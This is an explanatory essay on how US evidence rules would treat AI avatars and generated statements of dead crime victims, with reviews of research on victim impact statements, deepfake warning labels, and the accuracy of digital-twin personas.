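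Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School would expand the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI, then let judges use the existing exceptions to separate the trustworthy ones from the rest. His article, introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The proposal fits simulated personas well. The exception for present feelings presupposes a speaker who has feelings to report, so a persona's generated answer would not qualify. The impossibility of cross-examining an AI is not a good reason to leave its output outside the rule, because the rule already applies to statements by people who have since died and cannot be cross-examined either.

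A model trained on Joe's messages might also reproduce one of his sentences word for word. That sentence would be Joe's statement, but the original message, with its date and recipient, is the proper proof of it.

### What the dead may already say in court

Courts have long accepted some statements from dead people, under conditions that partly make up for their absence. A dying declaration is a statement a person makes about the cause or circumstances of their own death while believing it is imminent. Rule 804 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence admits these statements in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. The traditional justification is that few people would lie when they believe they are about to die, though this may overestimate how honest dying people are.

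The condition for admitting a dying declaration is strict. In *Shepard v. United States* (1933), a woman had told her nurse that her husband, an army doctor, had poisoned her. Justice Cardozo wrote that she needed "a settled hopeless expectation" of death, and the evidence showed that she had still hoped to recover. The Supreme Court overturned the husband's conviction.

Rule 804 also admits former testimony from an earlier trial, hearing or deposition if the party it is now used against had the chance and a similar motive to question the witness then. Someone who expects to die before a trial can therefore record a video deposition in which the other side's lawyer asks questions. Like the survivor interviews, the deposition preserves a person's recorded answers, but it has the added safeguard of questioning by an opposing lawyer.

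Under a third provision of Rule 804, usually called forfeiture by wrongdoing, a defendant who made a witness unavailable in order to silence them cannot object to the witness's earlier statements. In *Giles v. California* (2008), a man who had shot his former girlfriend claimed self-defence, and the prosecution used her earlier complaint to police that he had threatened to kill her. The Supreme Court held that he lost his right to object only if he had killed her to keep her from testifying. Frank shot Joe in a dispute over a fence, so the doctrine would not apply to him.

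All of these provisions require a statement that the person actually made. If a paramedic heard Joe say "I never touched him" as he died, she may repeat it in court. None of the provisions allows a relative or a model to compose what he might have said.

### The right to confront witnesses

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right to confront the witnesses against him. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the prosecution may not use an absent person's "testimonial" statement unless that person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Broadly, a statement is testimonial if its main purpose was to provide evidence for a prosecution. In *Michigan v. Bryant* (2011), the Court held that a wounded man's statement to police about who had shot him was not testimonial because the police were dealing with an emergency.

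Unlike Joe's letter to a friend, Anna's script is clearly testimonial, because she wrote it for a trial. The prosecutor could not play the avatar and call only the technician who made it. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), an expert passed on an absent analyst's findings to the jury, and the Supreme Court held that this violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses. The technician would be doing much the same with Anna's words. If Anna testifies, Frank's lawyer can question her, which solves the confrontation problem but leaves little reason to use the avatar.

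The generated answer may fall outside this right as well. In *United States v. Washington* (2007), a federal appeals court held that raw data from a laboratory machine were the machine's output, not a witness's statements. Unlike a blood-testing machine, a chatbot could answer questions from Frank's lawyer, but cross-examination tests a witness's memory, perception and honesty, and the lawyer could not test Joe's. Whether or not the persona changed its story under pressure, the jury could learn about the software but not about Joe.

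### Authentication

Under Rule 901, the party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims it is. Whether a simulation meets this standard therefore depends on what the party claims it is. Anna can truthfully claim that hers is a video she made about her brother, and can prove that in one sentence, but it would be false to claim that the video is her brother speaking.

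A friend who knows Joe's handwriting can authenticate the letter, but the avatar's reading of it raises a separate problem. Rule 1002 normally requires the original document, or a proper copy, to prove what the document contains. The avatar's performance is neither, so the prosecutor would still have to show the jury the letter.

Rule 901(b)(9) is the closest fit for the generated answer. It covers a process or system and calls for evidence that it "produces an accurate result". Courts accept a breath-testing machine without asking whether it has personal knowledge, because alcohol in the breath changes the reading and technicians can check the reading against known samples. A change in Joe's feelings that he never wrote down could not change the model's answer. Personas can be tested against a person's real answers, but there is no record of what Joe would have said about Frank that week,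 which is the answer the prosecutor needs.

The harder cases involve fakes that nobody admits to. Rule 901 lets a witness identify a voice because it is familiar. If someone faked a voicemail from Joe by cloning his voice, Anna might honestly identify the voice as his and be wrong, and Joe could not come to court to deny it. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier argue that the rules rest on an unstated assumption that people can tell genuine from synthetic media (their article is introduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026).

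### Unfair prejudice and the cheaper alternative

Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its probative value, meaning its power to prove something. Because the dangers must substantially outweigh that value, the rule favours admission, and a party cannot keep out evidence merely because it is moving.

In *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a judge should compare a piece of evidence with the alternatives. The government had to prove that Johnny Lynn Old Chief had an earlier felony conviction. He offered to admit it, but prosecutors insisted on telling the jury what the crime was. The Court held that his admission would have proved the same point with less risk of unfair prejudice.

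The comparison rules out the avatar that reads Joe's letter. The letter is admissible on its own, and the avatar adds only an invented delivery, like the cloned voice reading the soldier's letter. Whoever adjusts the software decides whether "I'm not angry with Frank any more" sounds peaceful, weary or sarcastic.

The case for admitting Anna's scripted avatar is weaker, because it proves nothing that her testimony would not, and jurors may attribute the message to Joe. A prosecutor could answer that, under Rule 105, the judge can tell the jury who wrote the script. The Arizona appeal judges thought that no disclaimer could cure the problem in their case. Even a judge who trusted such instructions more would have to ask why the jury should see the video when Anna is available to testify.

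### Animations, simulations and AI-enhanced video

The prosecutor might offer the avatar as an illustrative aid rather than as evidence. Rule 107, in force since December 2024, covers these aids, such as diagrams and models, which help a jury understand evidence or argument. A judge may allow an aid unless dangers such as unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweigh its usefulness. Jurors normally may not take it into their deliberations.

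Courts had already drawn a similar line for computer graphics. An animation illustrates what a witness has described. A simulation applies scientific principles to data to produce a conclusion, so the party offering it must show that the method is reliable. If an engineer testifies that a car skidded left and shows a cartoon of the skid, the cartoon depends on that testimony, whereas a program's calculation of the skid's direction is itself offered as proof.

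In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), prosecutors used an animation to illustrate their experts' account of how Michael Serge shot his wife. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court approved its use, observing that it had no sound, facial expressions or lifelike movement that might stir the jury's emotions. A simulated persona consists almost entirely of those features.

An avatar that repeats Anna's belief might count as an illustration of her testimony, but her sentence doesn't need illustrating. The best candidate for an avatar is a dead witness's deposition. Lawyers already have a colleague sit in the witness box and read out the answers. An avatar with the witness's face could read the same transcript, and the words would be the witness's own, given under oath and open to cross-examination at the time. But the avatar's delivery would still be invented, a problem that a neutral reader avoids. If the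 deposition is on video, the court can play the recording instead.

The generated answer counts as simulation because the model supplies the content. *State v. Puloka* (2024), apparently the first American criminal ruling on AI-enhanced video, concerned a milder kind of invention. Joshua Puloka, charged with killing three people outside a bar near Seattle, claimed self-defence, and his lawyers offered a bystander's phone video that they had sharpened with commercial AI software. The prosecution's expert testified that the software had added and removed visual information. The enhanced frames had about sixteen times as many pixels as the originals.

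Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced version. Washington courts require new scientific methods to be generally accepted by the relevant experts, and he found that forensic video analysts had not accepted this one. He also feared the trial would be sidetracked by arguments about how the software worked. The ruling concerned the tools of 2024, and analysts could come to accept later ones. But Puloka's lawyers at least started with footage of the event, and the jury could still watch the original. There is no original for the generated answer, because no one recorded Joe answering that question.

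### Where each version passes or fails

| Rule | Anna testifies | Avatar reads Joe's letter | Avatar reads Anna's script | Model generates the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (401) | Passes | Passes | Passes, as Anna's belief | Doubtful |
| Personal knowledge (602) | Passes for what she saw and heard | Passes, through Joe | No more than Anna's own | None, though the rule is written for witnesses |
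| Hearsay (801–804) | Not hearsay | Passes under 803(3) | Fails | Probably outside the rule |
| Confrontation | Passes | Passes | Fails unless Anna testifies | Probably does not apply |
| Authentication (901) | No exhibit to authenticate | Letter passes, but 1002 requires the letter itself | Passes only as Anna's video | Fails without proof of accuracy |
| Unfair prejudice (403) | Passes | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |

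A careful judge would let the jury hear Anna and read the letter, but would exclude both avatars and the generated answer. Frank's lawyer would have to object, which Horcasitas's lawyer did not do.

### Two draft rules for AI evidence

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, distinguish material that a party admits is AI-made from material that may be a fake presented as real. The drafting committee that Furman chairs has worked on a rule for each kind.

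Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that is acknowledged to be AI-generated. Under Rule 702, an expert who relies on software must show that the method is reliable. A party can now avoid that test by calling someone who merely ran the program, such as an officer who used a facial recognition system. The version published for comment in August 2025 applied the Rule 702 test to "machine-generated evidence" that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it.

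The committee heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its agenda book (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026). Some commentators saw no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought there already was one, especially in criminal cases. Most found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that, read literally, it would cover any computer printout. The law professor Andrea Roth suggested "computer-generated conclusions" instead, as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Some critics feared that the rule would invite AI evidence without a human expert, but Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this."

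The committee rewrote the draft in May 2026. It now covers evidence that is "a product of artificial intelligence". The party offering it must give notice and show that the evidence will help the jury, rests on sufficient data and comes from a reliable method reliably applied. This ordinarily requires an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge may accept other proof, such as validation studies. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether a jury can properly test evidence that meets these requirements if there is no expert to cross-examine. Furman's committee shares some of that concern, and its draft note recommends warning jurors that machine output can be wrong.

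The generated answer would probably come under this rule, since a model's inference about a dead man's feelings from a statistical analysis of his messages looks like expert opinion. The definition of AI fits a little awkwardly, because it covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" and does not mention generated speech. The rule probably would not cover Anna's scripted avatar, because the software produces the picture and sound but the assertion is hers, though the existing rules are enough to exclude it.

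Draft Rule 901(c) deals with suspected deepfakes. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", so an unsupported allegation cannot trigger an inquiry. The party offering the item must then persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft note says that a witness who recognises the item will not ordinarily be enough at that stage, because a fake can fool an honest witness.

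The committee has never published this draft for comment and is holding it in reserve because courts have seen few such disputes. In a January 2026 survey of federal judges, 15 of 931 respondents reported a challenge to a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake (Brinsa, 2026, *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*). Brinsa notes that the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to an indictment, though nobody has established that AI made the material.

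The draft would help Frank against a forged voicemail from Joe, but only after he had found some sign of forgery. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed listing such signs in the note, including odd metadata, a missing original file and gaps in the record of who held it. These signs are useful when the supposed speaker is dead, because they do not depend on him to deny the recording. They also favour whoever controls the phone and accounts, which in a homicide case may be the victim's family or the police.

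Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts before going further, and in June the judges who supervise it left Rule 707 for more study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. On 15 October, in Boston, the committee heard from a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee that she did not expect science to provide a way to detect AI images, according to Brinsa. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, if Anna sincerely believed she recognised the voice on a forged voicemail, a judge could find the recording authentic enough for the jury to hear.

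## How strongly such videos affect judges, jurors and viewers

A judge deciding whether to exclude a video under Rule 403 has to guess how it would affect viewers. Opponents of courtroom avatars usually guess that a lifelike simulation of a dead person moves a decision-maker more than the same words read aloud, and that labeling the video as AI-generated does not undo the effect. They are right only if victim statements can affect sentencing, the synthetic face and voice add to the effect of the words, and viewers keep relying on a video they know is synthetic. Researchers have tested labels fairly well and victim statements often, with conflicting results, but they have hardly tested the face and voice.

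### Whether victim statements change sentences

US states began giving victims a right to be heard in court in 1982, and all fifty had done so by 2000. If victims' statements lengthen prison sentences, sentences in each state should rise after that state changed its law. The psychologists Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki (2025) tested this in *Balancing Emotional Scales*, using 918,152 records of people imprisoned for a single robbery, rape or assault in 21 states between 1983 and 2009. They found no significant change for any of these crimes. They also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models account for the same data. The robbery records were about 76 times as likely under a model that ignored the new laws as under one that included them, and the assault records were 250 times as likely.

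The records show only when victims gained the right to speak, not who used it, so the comparison could easily miss a small change in the average sentence. If one victim in ten made a statement and each statement added 10% to the sentence, the average would rise by only 1%. The records also cover only people who went to prison, so they cannot show whether a statement turns a lighter punishment into a prison term.

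Canadian evidence suggests that victim statements may affect sentencing. In *The influence of victim impact statements and offender character on sentencing*, a thesis covering 1,992 sentencing decisions, victim statements predicted whether the offender went to prison, especially when the offender had offered no evidence of good character. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Dufour and colleagues (2023) of more than 1,000 real decisions, which found longer sentences where victims spoke instead of writing and where more victims made statements. But victims also made statements more often when the crime was more severe, so severity may explain both the statements and the longer sentences.

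Experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same case. In *Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, Paternoster and Deise (2011) showed potential jurors a recording of a real death penalty hearing, with the victim impact testimony edited out for some of them. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *The Effect of Victim Impact Evidence in Capital Trials*, 62.5% of the 73 people who saw the testimony would have voted for death, compared with 17.5% of the 62 who did not see it. The testimony made viewers angrier and more sympathetic to the victim, and the sympathy accounted for part of the difference. The effect is very large, but the study used testimony from only one trial.

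Kahhale and colleagues found a much weaker effect with written statements. Their online volunteers read a police report of a car burglary and assault, then chose a prison term. Some also read a statement by the victim, the defendant or both. In the first experiment, with 183 people, the victim's statement alone raised the average term from 4.2 years to 6.3. In the repeat, with 233 people, the average fell from 4.5 years to 3.9. When the researchers pooled the two experiments, the victim's statement had an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which they could not distinguish from zero. The defendant's statement, in which he expressed remorse, shortened sentences by 0.54 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with victims by default, so a victim's statement adds little.

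However, the experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect. Detecting an effect of size d four times out of five takes roughly 16/d² people in each of two groups. For d = 0.15 that is about 700 per group, and the two experiments had 416 people in total.

West, Boppre and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Impact Statements on Jurors' Decisions and Perceptions*, also found that impact statements had little effect on the sentences mock jurors chose in a death penalty case. Each juror considered one of eight versions of the case, which varied in whether they included statements about the loss of the victim, whether they included statements about what the defendant's execution would mean, and whether the evidence favoured death or mercy. The strength of the evidence and the jurors' view of the defendant strongly predicted the sentence.

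Kunst and colleagues (2021) reviewed 36 studies in *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions* and concluded that it was too early to say whether victim impact statements have a systematic effect. Skorinko and colleagues break the review's results down by type of decision. Five of the seven experiments on sentencing found harsher sentences, but only seven of the 24 on the death penalty found more votes for death, and none of the five studies of court files found an association. This tally is rough because it counts a small study that missed a real effect as evidence of no effect.

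The content of a victim impact statement may matter more than whether one is given. In Skorinko and colleagues' own four experiments, with 881 participants, statements describing severe consequences typically made the defendant seem more to blame than statements describing mild ones. Schweitzer, Wilkowski and colleagues (2017), in *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, showed 581 mock jurors the penalty phase of a capital trial. Angry testimony led to more death sentences, but sad testimony did not. The Pelkey avatar expressed forgiveness, so findings about anger and sadness are a poor guide to its effect.

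### The same words on paper and on video

There is some reason to expect that seeing a victim's face affects people's judgments. Paternoster and Deise drew on the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to care more about one particular person than about a statistic. An avatar makes a dead victim about as identifiable as possible.

Psychologists have long compared trials on video with the same trials on paper. When Brian Bornstein reviewed the few comparisons available in 1999, most had found no difference in outcomes, though two had found more guilty verdicts after video.

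Two recent experiments are closer to the avatar because they used simulations of dead people. In *Resurrecting Historical Figures*, 813 people were split between watching a deepfake of Albert Einstein or Marie Curie recounting their life and reading the same words. The readers became more absorbed in the story, which in turn led them to find the message more credible, identify more with the scientist and be more willing to share the message. *Deepfaking the Past* (Soto-Sanfiel and Fu, 2026) used the same two scientists and questioned 332 Americans twice, a week apart. Both times, readers remembered more and judged the account more truthful than viewers did, and viewers' belief in it faded faster.

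These results count against the assumption that a talking face always persuades better, but the experiments differ from a court hearing in several ways. Everyone knows that Einstein is dead, and many viewers may treat a talking Einstein as a gimmick. At the Arizona hearing, ten people had just spoken in support of the man on the screen. Text is also an odd baseline, since the alternative in court is a sister reading aloud in person. No participant in either experiment had to decide a punishment.

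Lu and Chu (2023) studied deepfakes of dead people speaking about drunk driving and domestic violence, subjects closer to those of a criminal court. According to the University of Florida's *Chris Chu Co-Authors Research Papers on Deepfake Narratives*, reactions depended on how real the video seemed and on the compassion and surprise it aroused. If realism matters, experiments with older software probably understate the effect of current avatars. The Pelkey video was new to everyone in the courtroom, but such videos may affect judges less as the surprise wears off.

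### What a label changes

The evidence on warning labels is stronger. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments whose hypotheses and methods were registered in advance. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. An actor played the official, and the researchers replaced his face with another actor's. Some viewers first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

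Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 to +3, where 0 meant "impossible to say". In the first experiment, the average was 0.87 among people who saw the deepfake with the warning and −0.40 in the control group. If the warning had been fully effective, the two groups would have had the same average, because a fabricated confession is not evidence.

The second experiment added a general warning that deepfakes exist. The third used a newer kind of fake, an AI-generated vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The table gives the share of viewers who believed the confession and cited the video as a reason.

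| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribe, genuine recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Meat, genuine recording | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The share was 10% in the control group of the bribe experiment. The specific warning therefore removed about half of the deepfake's effect on this measure and nearly two-thirds of its effect on the guilt scale. Even among the 30 people who read the warning and accepted that the influencer's video was fake, half still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat. When those 30 explained how they knew it was fake, 24 cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. As the software improves, there will be fewer visible flaws to back up the warnings.

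One weakness is that the official and his crime were invented. Film viewers call a character guilty even though they know an actor is speaking, and some participants may have judged the official the same way. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they cannot rule this out, though nothing in the participants' written explanations suggested it.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern with much larger samples, two groups of 1,250 people in the UK. Clark and Lewandowsky were among the co-authors, so this is not a fully independent check. In the video, a synthetic witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A deepfake warning lowered viewers' ratings of his guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those from people who saw no video. In the second experiment, the researchers also introduced the witness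 to some viewers as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. This introduction and the warning together removed only about half of the video's effect.

In the first experiment, British participants unexpectedly found the witness more convincing when she spoke with an Indian accent than with a British one. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. The same may be true when the voice imitates a familiar person.

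Damage to a reputation may also outlast belief in the video. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study of more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe fake videos of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The bad feeling had largely faded within a week, but a judge who passes sentence on the same day would decide before then.

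These findings count against laws that rely on labels alone, and they give some support to the Arizona appeal judges' view of disclaimers. But the experiments tested a simpler task than the one the judge had. Their viewers should have ignored the video completely, whereas Pelkey's sister sincerely believed the words she wrote for his avatar, so a well-informed judge would give them the same weight as her own testimony. Nobody seems to have tested whether a label can lead viewers to do that, or whether naming the scriptwriter helps.

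### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown mock jurors or judges an avatar of a dead crime victim. A good one would keep the script fixed and change only the delivery. One group of participants would see no statement, and each of the others would watch one of these videos:

- The victim's sister reads the script and explains that she wrote it.
- A synthetic stranger reads it, after the same explanation.
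- The victim's avatar speaks it, after an announcement that AI made the video.
- The victim's avatar speaks it, after an announcement that AI made the video and the sister wrote every word.

Comparing the sister's reading with no statement would measure the effect of her words. Comparing her reading with the avatar that names her as the author would measure what the dead man's face and voice add. If the synthetic stranger had the same effect as that avatar, the cause would be the novelty of the technology rather than the victim's likeness.

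Participants should choose a sentence within a legal range and say how sure they are that the victim forgave the defendant. An avatar might leave sentences unchanged and still make people surer of what a dead man felt. That would support the appeal judges' point about attribution, but not the claim that avatars make punishments harsher. The researchers should test both a forgiving script and an angry one, and include a statement from the defendant, which had the larger effect in Kahhale and colleagues' experiments.

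If the avatar adds only 0.15 standard deviations, each group needs about 700 people, and the whole design more than 6,000. Spearing and colleagues paid participants just over £1 each, so a study this large would be expensive but feasible.

### From mock jurors to a judge

Volunteers in such experiments spend a few minutes on an invented case, usually alone, and their decisions send nobody to prison. They may also know little about normal sentences. At least one participant in Kahhale and colleagues' study chose 40 years for the car burglary and assault. A judge has sentenced many people, works within statutory limits and often has to give reasons that an appeal court can read. Mock-juror studies apply most directly to trials and death penalty cases, where juries decide. They can show which features of a video ordinary people respond to, but not how many months a feature would add to a judge's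 sentence.

The prison records are better evidence about judges, who imposed most of those sentences. They suggest that judges as a group did not become harsher when victims gained the right to speak. They cannot show how a judge reacts to an unusually powerful statement, and they end in 2009, long before anyone could have shown an avatar in court.

Judges struggle to disregard some kinds of information. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) gave 265 judges invented cases, some of which contained facts they were legally required to ignore. Settlement demands and a rape complainant's sexual history still affected their decisions, but they set aside a confession that police had obtained by violating the suspect's right to a lawyer. So legal training helps judges ignore only some kinds of material. Nobody has established whether avatars are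 among them, and Judge Lang's response to the Pelkey video is only one example.

Researchers could test this directly by asking each judge to sentence several invented cases, with a relative reading the statement in some and an avatar speaking it in others. Comparing each judge's sentences in the two conditions would remove much of the variation between lenient and severe judges. A few hundred judges might then be enough, which matters because few researchers could recruit thousands.

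## What fidelity to a dead person means and how it can be tested

A judge can give an avatar's words the right weight only by knowing how closely the avatar matches the dead person. Fidelity is the usual word for that match, and it can mean four different things:

- Likeness: the persona looks and sounds like the person.
- Agreement with the record: its statements match the person's letters, recordings and other documents.
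- Prediction: it gives the answer the person would have given to a question nobody asked them.
- Agreement with memory: people who knew the person recognise them in it.

A persona can match the record of a person's life but not the memories of someone who knew them. One volunteer in Manning and colleagues' study chatted with a simulation of his stepfather that had the man's background right. Then it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used, and the volunteer could not get back into the conversation. For another volunteer, the chatbot that talked about her grandmother resembled her more than the one that spoke as her, because her grandmother had never really held conversations, only delivered monologues. The researchers had not known this, so the resemblance was an accident.

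Relatives are good judges of manner, but the volunteers cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was correct. A persona could therefore satisfy a whole family while inventing facts. A good likeness can be an even weaker guide to what the person would have said. The Pelkey avatar would have been just as good a likeness whatever script his sister had written for it.

| Meaning | What to compare the persona with | Can anyone check it after the death? |
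|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Photographs and recordings | Yes |
| Agreement with the record | Letters, messages, interviews | Yes, on topics the record covers |
| Prediction | The person's own new answers | No, but tests on living people give an estimate |
| Agreement with memory | The judgement of relatives and friends | Yes, though they may disagree |

A persona may also be convincing without resembling anyone in particular. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) separates fidelity to a particular person from general human-likeness, which a successful fictional character also has. Brunet would measure fidelity by asking an evaluator to tell the original from the copy. If the evaluator is right in a fraction *a* of trials, the copy scores 1 − |2*a* − 1|. An evaluator who can only guess is right half the time, so the copy scores 1. If the evaluator is right three times in four, it scores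 0.5. The score depends on the evaluator, so a persona that scores 1 with a sentencing judge might score close to 0 with the dead person's widow.

### Testing prediction on living people

Testing how well a simulation predicts a person's answers requires a living person. Researchers collect information about a volunteer, give it to a language model, put new questions to both and count the matches. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each volunteer for two hours about their life and opinions. The researchers gave the model the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate the person. Volunteers and simulations then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes, behaviour and circumstances.

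Two weeks later the volunteers answered the survey again, and only 81.25% of their answers were the same as before. It would be unreasonable to ask a simulation to match people better than they match themselves, so Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = (simulation's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with their own earlier answers)

The simulations matched 68.85% of the volunteers' answers, and 68.85 / 81.25 is about 0.85.

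The simulations got nearly one question in three wrong, despite a normalised accuracy of 0.85. Random answers would have matched the person's answers 27% of the time, a normalised accuracy of 0.33. Simulations given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 0.71, so the two-hour interview added 0.14.

Park and colleagues have since rerun the test with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, and given it survey answers as well as the interviews. These simulations matched people's answers on about 73% of the questions, while people matched their own answers on 80% when asked again, a ratio of roughly 0.91. Newer models and more information help with surveys, but they did not help with five economic games in which volunteers decided how to share real money or whether to trust a partner. No prompted simulation predicted people's choices better than assuming everyone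 would make the average choice. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may reveal how people see themselves without showing what they do when something is at stake. Forgiving a killer is a choice with a lot at stake, so the game results may be a better guide than the survey results to how well a simulation can predict it.

### What the digital-twin studies found

Researchers now often call a simulation of a particular living person a digital twin. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave twins a harder test than a standard survey, which a model may have seen in training. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about themselves. They gave each twin all of its person's earlier answers. Accuracy was 1 minus the gap between the person's answer and the twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If the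 person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, accuracy was 0.83. They also measured how well the twins' answers tracked the differences between people.

| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
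| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Twins given hundreds of extra answers were no more accurate, within the margin of error, than twins given only 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did help the twins rank people, but a correlation of 0.2 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a simulation can score well while capturing little of the individual. They split each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If most people rate their trust in doctors at about 5 out of 7, a model that answers 5 for everybody will seldom be far wrong, even though it uses no information about any individual. In four public datasets, the models' predictions explained between 1.8% and 10.8% of the variation in people's deviations. Using the average of other people's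 answers was more accurate than the language model in all four.

Some of that variation is noise that no model could predict. In one dataset, volunteers answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as with someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. Fine-tuning the model on human answers reduced the amount recovered, in one dataset from 5.67 percentage points to 0.52.

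None of this refutes the figure of 0.85, but it limits what anyone can infer from it, because much of the agreement comes from what people have in common. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. Only six compared the predictions with each participant's answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have predicted those answers.

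The studies differ on how much rich information helps. Peng and colleagues' digital twins were closer to a generic model than to the people they were modeled on. In Park and colleagues' rerun, simulations given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time. Long interviews may capture something that questionnaires miss. But both groups used information that living people had provided for research. The dead mostly leave messages about other things, so a persona built from a phone archive will probably do worse than either group's simulations.

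### Why the test stops at death

A maker can run a partial version of the test on a dead person, for example by withholding the last year of letters from the model, asking it questions that those letters answer, and comparing the answers. This is worth doing, but it covers only the subjects the person chose to write about and what they were willing to tell their correspondents. The maker also cannot compute normalised accuracy, because its divisor comes from the person taking the survey again two weeks later.

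Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, address the same problem for patients who can no longer make decisions. They propose fine-tuning a language model on a patient's own data to predict which treatment the patient would have wanted. They concede that nobody can be certain such a prediction is right, because there may be no record of the patient's wishes, and even a patient who recovers may have been changed by the illness. They recommend testing the method on competent people with imagined scenarios and comparing it with the alternatives. The equivalent for simulations of the dead would be to build personas of living volunteers from the same kind of archive, by the same method, and publish the error rate. A buyer would then know how accurate the method is in general, but not how accurate a particular dead person's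 persona is.

Results for famous people would not fill this gap. *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's skill at playing well-known figures may not carry over to obscure ones, about whom it learned little or nothing in training.

### How personas go wrong

The most common distortion in Peng and colleagues' data was flattening. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins were also more likely than the people they modelled to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and they tracked those people less well on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) found that, in tests of judgement, its twins behaved more like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory than like human beings. A persona of a bitter, inconsistent man would probably come out calmer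 and nicer than he was. "I forgive you" is a very socially acceptable answer, so there is particular reason to doubt it when a model produces it.

A persona can also fade during a conversation. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each, 14 of them the student's. Language models rated the symptoms shown in each stretch of conversation on a clinical scale from 0 to 54. Without any correction, the average fell from 27.5 at the start to 7.6 at the end. Repeating the full description partway through slowed the later decline by 35% to 38%. A tailored instruction, which another model wrote after checking which symptoms had faded, slowed it by 87%. No correction stopped it entirely. A list of symptoms is a cruder target than a particular person,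 so the numbers may not apply to a griefbot. But the persona faded within fourteen replies, and a conversation with a simulated parent could easily run longer.

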